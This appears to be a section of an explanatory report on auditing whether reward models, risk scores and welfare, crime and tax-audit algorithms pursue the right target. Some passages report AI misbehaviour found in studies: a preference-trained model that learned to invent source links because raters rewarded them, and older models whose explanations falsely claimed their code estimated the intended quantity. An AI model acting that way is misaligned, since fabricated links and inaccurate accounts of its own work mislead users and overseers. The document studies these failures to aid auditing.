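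How the model learned the habit mattered more. The oracles' descriptions led to the right habit an average of 41 per cent of the time for the directly trained models, but only about 11 per cent of the time when Szablewski and colleagues taught the habit as part of a normal round of preference training. Of their methods, this one is closest to how a real preference dataset would teach an unwanted behaviour. The models had only about a billion parameters and the habits were trivial, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. They still suggest that an inspector should ask for the reward model or the preference data before trying to reconstruct the target from the finished model.

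### Judging whether the reward is the right one

A readable reward shows people what gets a high score, but they still have to decide whether it should. That decision is easy for padding, because nobody who asks for a helpful answer wants needless words. An inspector can confirm that the reward favours padding by testing it on a few edited answers. Flattery is nearly as easy to judge when the user's claim is plainly false or, as with the physics questions, meaningless.

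A penalty on uncertainty is harder to judge. The raters in HH-RLHF penalized answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. That is reasonable if the model knew the answer and was being evasive, but if it didn't know, the penalty teaches it to sound confident anyway. The feature's description fits both cases, so an inspector would have to check what the model knew in a sample of them.

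Links to sources were a more misleading case in the Dolci study. After training, the model gave many more links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects. This looked like an improvement until the researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all were invented. Goodfire describes the model as having learned what helpfulness looks like to a rater. Someone reading the features would have seen that the training encouraged links to resources, and might well have approved of it.

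Anyone can check whether a link works, but many false statements are much harder to check. A rater who can't detect the error will reward the answer for being clear, detailed and confident, and an inspector with the same knowledge may then read those features and find nothing wrong. In the permissiveness experiment, one of the methods that missed the problem reported that the reward favoured "factual accuracy and informative detail". A language model had scored that objective by reading the answers. If the model couldn't detect the errors either, the method could give the same description to a reward for merely sounding accurate. Marks raised this difficulty about "true" and "true according to smart humans".

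The methods for reading preferences are weakest on factual correctness. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues' readable reward model beat GPT-4.1 overall on RewardBench 2, but scored 68.5 on factual accuracy against GPT-4.1's 82.9. SparseRM did well at preferring truthful answers, but its training pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known correct answers.

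An auditor could use questions of that kind to test a reward model directly. The most useful would be ones that raters often get wrong, each paired with a correct answer and a convincing false one. If the reward model scored the false answers higher, and raters had preferred them too, the target would be at fault. The auditor could then examine the features to find out why the false answers scored higher, perhaps because of their confident tone or invented references, and search the preference data for other pairs where the same features had determined the choice.

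## What training code and outcome data can establish

A model's training script specifies which column of the records the model learned to predict and which cases it learned from, both of which an inspector with only the weights must infer. Reading the code is therefore an easy way to catch some wrong targets, particularly those caused by decision dependency, where one line of code can determine what a model estimates.

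### One line that changes the target

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models write that line correctly. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write risk-prediction code in three settings where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. The child welfare code should predict whether a child will be reported to a hotline again if nobody investigates the current report. The health care code should predict a patient's costs without a care-management programme, and the employment code should predict a jobseeker's earnings without a training course.

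Write T = 1 for people who received the intervention and T = 0 for those who didn't. The intended target, the expected outcome without intervention, can then be rewritten in terms of recorded data:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality relies on the assumptions already described for child-welfare hotlines, that X includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of going untreated. The second relies on much less, because the recorded outcome of someone who didn't receive the intervention is their outcome without it.

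A developer can estimate the right-hand side by deleting the treated cases before training. In the invented example of the frail patients, doctors left 10 in 100 untreated, and 6 of those 10 died. The untreated records therefore give the correct risk of 60 per cent, whereas all the records together gave 15 per cent. Zhang and Coston also accepted code that used T as an input and set it to zero when predicting, and code that gave untreated cases extra weight to stand in for similar treated ones.

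Each request described the setting, listed the columns and showed ten example rows. The prompt had seven versions with different amounts of guidance. For three of these versions, the table gives the percentage of responses whose code estimated the intended target. The older group is six models tested in August 2026, and the newer group is five that became available by September.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
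|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| None | Newer | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, in plain words | Older | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, in plain words | Newer | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models were evidently capable of the necessary statistics, since they applied them when given a plain description of the setting. Without that description, they mostly didn't. They did better on employment than on child welfare. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote suitable code in all 30 unguided employment responses but in only 7 of 30 for child welfare. Familiarity may explain the difference. The employment data are famous among economists who study this problem, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training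 data included that literature.

The explanations that came with the code were often better than the code. Fifty-seven per cent of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses included text acknowledging that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but no code to account for this. Of these 86 responses, 63 also included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. An analyst would learn from this warning that the target was wrong, but would not learn it by running the code and checking only its accuracy.

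Explanations could also be falsely reassuring. When older models received plain-language context, about 8 per cent of their responses described the code as estimating the intended target, but nearly all of that code didn't. In one response, the code trained on every child's record, but the explanation described it as ranking cases by their risk if nobody investigated. Such descriptions almost disappeared with the newer models.

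Analysts may not catch these errors. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour.

### What the code leaves out

The code can show that a developer deleted the treated cases, but not whether deleting them was enough. Suppose doctors had treated all the frail patients except the 10 who looked strongest, judging by something nobody recorded, and only 3 of those 10 died. The same script would estimate a risk of 30 per cent instead of 60. The script and the records would look the same if the true risk were 30 per cent. To find the error, someone would have to ask the doctors how they chose whom to treat.

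Language models rarely raised this problem. When the prompt told them to train on untreated cases, the older models named an assumption behind that procedure in 2 per cent of the responses that followed the instruction, and the newer models did so in 21 per cent.

The health-care results also show how narrow a repair can be. Every response that Zhang and Coston counted as correct still predicted cost, which the hospital audit had shown to be a poor measure of illness. Only about 0.9 per cent of the patient records involved enrolment in the programme, so deleting them would probably change most predictions very little, whereas the choice of cost as the label affects everyone. A reader of the code could see the word "cost" and object to it, but that objection would depend on knowledge about patients.

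Finished code also records little about why its developers chose a label. The data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed revised their targets when they ran into difficulties. One dropped a model with several outcomes because it made the code unreliable, and kept a single outcome that captured the goal less well. Another predicted heart problems from diabetes rather than kidney problems, accepting a somewhat less valid target for better performance.

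Some targets were copied from other teams. A participant working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because others had done so. The developer of an essay-scoring tool likewise adopted the field's standard measure of success, an accuracy metric, and found that the most accurate model never gave the top mark, which some students made dozens of attempts to get. Someone reading the admissions script would see the 3.0 threshold but would have to ask the team to learn that it was a convention.

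### Testing for a quantity the model shouldn't predict

Outcome data can be useful even when nobody has recorded the intended quantity. Coston's test compares a model's errors on acceptable proxies with its errors on an impermissible one, and it needs only the model's scores and records of those outcomes. Comparing raw scores would be unfair, because a score meant as the probability of good grades could be far from the probability of being a woman and still contain information about gender. Coston therefore sets aside some data and uses it to fit a separate curve for each outcome, which converts the scores into probabilities of that outcome.

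When there are several acceptable proxies, the test ranks the prediction errors for each person, with 1 for the outcome that the model predicts best. It then checks whether the impermissible proxy's average rank is worse than chance would explain, by repeatedly shuffling each person's errors among the outcomes and recalculating the average.

Coston sets the chance of wrongly passing a model at 5 per cent, but sets no limit on the chance of failing a sound one. A sound model can fail because the sample was too small, so Coston recommends collecting more data before drawing conclusions from a failure.

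In the admissions example, a simple model used law-school admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether students' first-year law grades would be above the median. The acceptable proxies for success were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was added as a fourth outcome, it was the worst-predicted for 46 per cent of people and the best-predicted for only 2 per cent, so the model passed. The model failed when race, coded as white or non-white, was used instead of gender, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent.

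The failure on race is harder to interpret than these figures suggest, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, a score containing no information would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, which is nearly right for 93 per cent of them. On grades split at the median, it would do no better than a coin toss. Race would therefore rank as better predicted than grades for most people. Recalibration doesn't remove this advantage, and the advantage may explain why a second model, trained to hide race and only weakly correlated with it, also failed.

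The original model's AU-ROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, provides better evidence against it. The model's scores separated white from non-white students with an AU-ROC of 0.89, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar and 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict. An admissions office would have good reason to worry about this gap, whatever the result of the formal test.

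### When nobody records the intended quantity

Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Liu and colleagues report that more than 60 per cent of Americans live in places where risk assessments inform judges' decisions about defendants.

Nobody can observe all reoffending, so Coston used re-arrest within two years as the acceptable proxy, with strong reservations. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass on either, though it failed only narrowly on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The AU-ROC was 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for race, so the scores were only slightly better at identifying people whom the police would re-arrest than people under 25.

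Even a model that predicted arrest much better than age or race does could be a poor guide to offending, because many crimes go undetected, police enforce the law more intensively in some places than others, and members of some groups are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. The data also cover only defendants who were free to reoffend, although courts use the scores for people they may decide to detain.

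Arrest records alone can't separate differences in offending from differences in policing. Suppose 30 per cent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police catch 60 per cent of the offenders in one and 30 per cent in the other. The arrest rates are 18 and 9 per cent, and a model that predicts arrest accurately will score the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. The records would look the same if offending were twice as common in the first neighbourhood and police were equally effective in both. The hospital auditors could settle a similar question with blood tests, but no comparable test exists for offending.

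Several imperfect measures can sometimes replace a single accurate one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method for social scientists who use language models to label texts, for example by whether an online post accuses an official of corruption. The method builds on mathematical results from the 1970s and applies to any hidden category with at least three error-prone measures.

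A yes-or-no example shows why three sources are needed. Suppose an unknown share π of people have offended, and each source says yes or no about every person. Each source has two unknown rates, its chance of saying yes about an offender and its chance of saying yes about anyone else. With π, that makes seven unknowns. The three answers can combine in eight ways, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data give seven independent numbers. Two sources would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

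Agreement between the sources carries the information. Let dⱼ be the difference between source j's two rates. If the sources make their errors independently, the covariance of sources 1 and 2, which measures how much more often they both say yes than chance would produce, is

c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

The other pairs follow the same pattern. A corresponding measure for all three sources together is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃

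The differences cancel out in the ratio

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / (π(1 − π))

For example, if each covariance is 0.04 and t is 0.012, the ratio is 2.25, so π is either 0.2 or 0.8. Both values fit the data equally well, because swapping the names "offender" and "non-offender" leaves every frequency unchanged. Egami and Shin resolve this with an anchoring rule, such as assuming that a particular source gives a yes more often for offenders than for non-offenders. Under that assumption, π is 0.2 and each source's difference is 0.5.

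An auditor could use the recovered error rates to check a risk score. Suppose that 60 per cent of offenders and 10 per cent of other people have an arrest record. Egami and Shin's correction replaces each yes or no, written X = 1 or 0, with

M = (X − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1)

Someone with an arrest record is assigned 1.8 and someone without one is assigned −0.2. These numbers are meaningless for an individual, but their average across a group gives the share who have offended. If 30 per cent of a group have records, the average is 0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.4, so 40 per cent have offended. The auditor could make this calculation for people of different races with the same risk score, provided the error rates were estimated separately for each race.

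The method relies on the assumption that the sources err independently, which crime data will often violate. If the three sources are police stops, arrests and convictions, heavy policing of a neighbourhood will raise all of them for its residents. The method would then count some of the agreement between the sources as evidence of offending. Egami and Shin relax the assumption by letting errors share causes that researchers have recorded, so an auditor who knew where people lived could estimate the rates separately for each neighbourhood. Unrecorded shared causes would still bias the answer.

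With only three sources, there are as many unknowns as independent numbers, so a false assumption can fit the data perfectly. A fourth source allows a test for inconsistency. But four measures of how closely the police watch someone could agree very well and pass that test, and the hidden category they identified would be police attention. An anonymous survey or reports from victims would be more useful as a third source than another police record, because their errors have different causes from those in police records.

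Egami and Shin also describe a safer alternative for researchers who can obtain correct labels for a small random sample. They can use the sample to correct the imperfect measures without assuming anything about how the errors arise. Nobody can do this for offending in general, but a welfare office can come closer by thoroughly investigating a random sample of claimants.

### Opening up two cities' welfare models

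*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI systems in use are still scarce. One unusually well-documented evaluation covers a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank people on welfare for fraud investigations, which could involve home visits and benefit cuts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the news organization Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally left the records in a file of charts. The records included each person's inputs but not the fraud labels.

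The model used 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, so the journalists tested it by changing inputs and comparing the scores. They made one copy of the records in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

These tests showed what the model relied on, but not whether people with higher scores had broken the rules more often, because the journalists had neither the labels nor the results of later investigations. Even with the labels, they would have needed to know how the city chose whom to investigate, since investigators record more fraud in groups they search more thoroughly.

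The training data combined people the city had investigated at random with cases chosen through anonymous tips and through campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Internal documents showed that this selection raised the share of people with a label indicating some "illegality" to about half, compared with about 21 per cent in the random sample.

The records also showed what looks more like a learned bug. Age was by far the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores. But when the journalists compared the records with public statistics, they found that only 52 people in the training data were under 27. A representative sample the same size as the training data would have contained about 880.

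The "illegality" label covered a wide range of conduct. Rotterdam told the journalists that people on welfare must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that it wanted to discover such changes quickly. Such a label, like the British one for benefit claims, can include honest mistakes. Gilman, writing in a Harvard law journal, says these account for much of what governments had called fraud. The label may have suited Rotterdam's purpose if the city wanted to correct payments, but it was wrong if the city wanted to find cheats. The city's explanation of what it counted is much better evidence of that mismatch than anything the journalists found in the 500 trees.

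The Amsterdam case is a fuller test because the city built a glass-box model and outsiders could also examine outcomes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an additive model with 15 inputs that scored new welfare applications. The city gave the journalists its code and documentation, and ran their analyses on its own data so it could share totals without releasing anyone's records.

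The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. The training label recorded whether staff had considered a past case "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. A model could therefore predict caseworkers' suspicions accurately without being good at finding incorrect applications. The input curves would show the difference only to a reader who already knew which suspicions were unfounded.

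Before using the model on live applications, the city had experts re-investigate cases the model had flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. The city changed how much weight each group's examples received and retrained the model, and the gap nearly closed. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. The pilot mostly led to more investigations, and the share that found a problem improved little. The city shelved the model that November.

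The outcome data showed that the model had failed, but not that the label was the cause. The outcomes were reviewers' judgments of whether each application had deserved investigation, and the reviewers may have shared the earlier caseworkers' assumptions. Some of the excess investigations probably came from a badly chosen threshold. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, while the city's ordinary process had flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias had reversed, even though it had a readable model, the code and the pilot results.

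In both cities, the clearest evidence about the label came from officials and documents describing how the city had produced it. The models showed what a person's score depended on, and in Amsterdam the outcomes showed that acting on the scores had not achieved what the city wanted. Amsterdam could have tested how much of that failure was due to the label by training the same model to predict confirmed errors in applications and comparing the two versions.

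### Changing the target of tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison of that kind for American tax audits. It estimates that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record taxpayers' race, so examining its selection algorithm could not have revealed a race input, and the researchers had to estimate the disparity indirectly.

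South Seattle Emerald's *Weekend Reads* (2023) reports that the researchers considered whether the agency was trying to find returns likely to understate tax, find the largest unpaid sums, or catch mistaken claims for refundable credits, which can pay people more than they owe. The main example of these credits is the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. Black taxpayers who claimed it did underreport tax somewhat more often than other claimants, but not nearly enough to explain the difference in audits.

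Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the disparity among these claimants to a policy of prioritizing overclaimed credits over other kinds of underreporting. They calculate that selecting returns by total underreported tax, while auditing the same number of credit claimants, would lower the Black share of those audited and detect more unpaid tax. Auditors would spend more time on business income and less on whether a child qualified as a dependant.

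Each audit would also cost more. An agency that wanted to collect unpaid tax would have reason to call its old target wrong, but one that mainly wanted to check credit claims cheaply could keep that target after seeing the same results.
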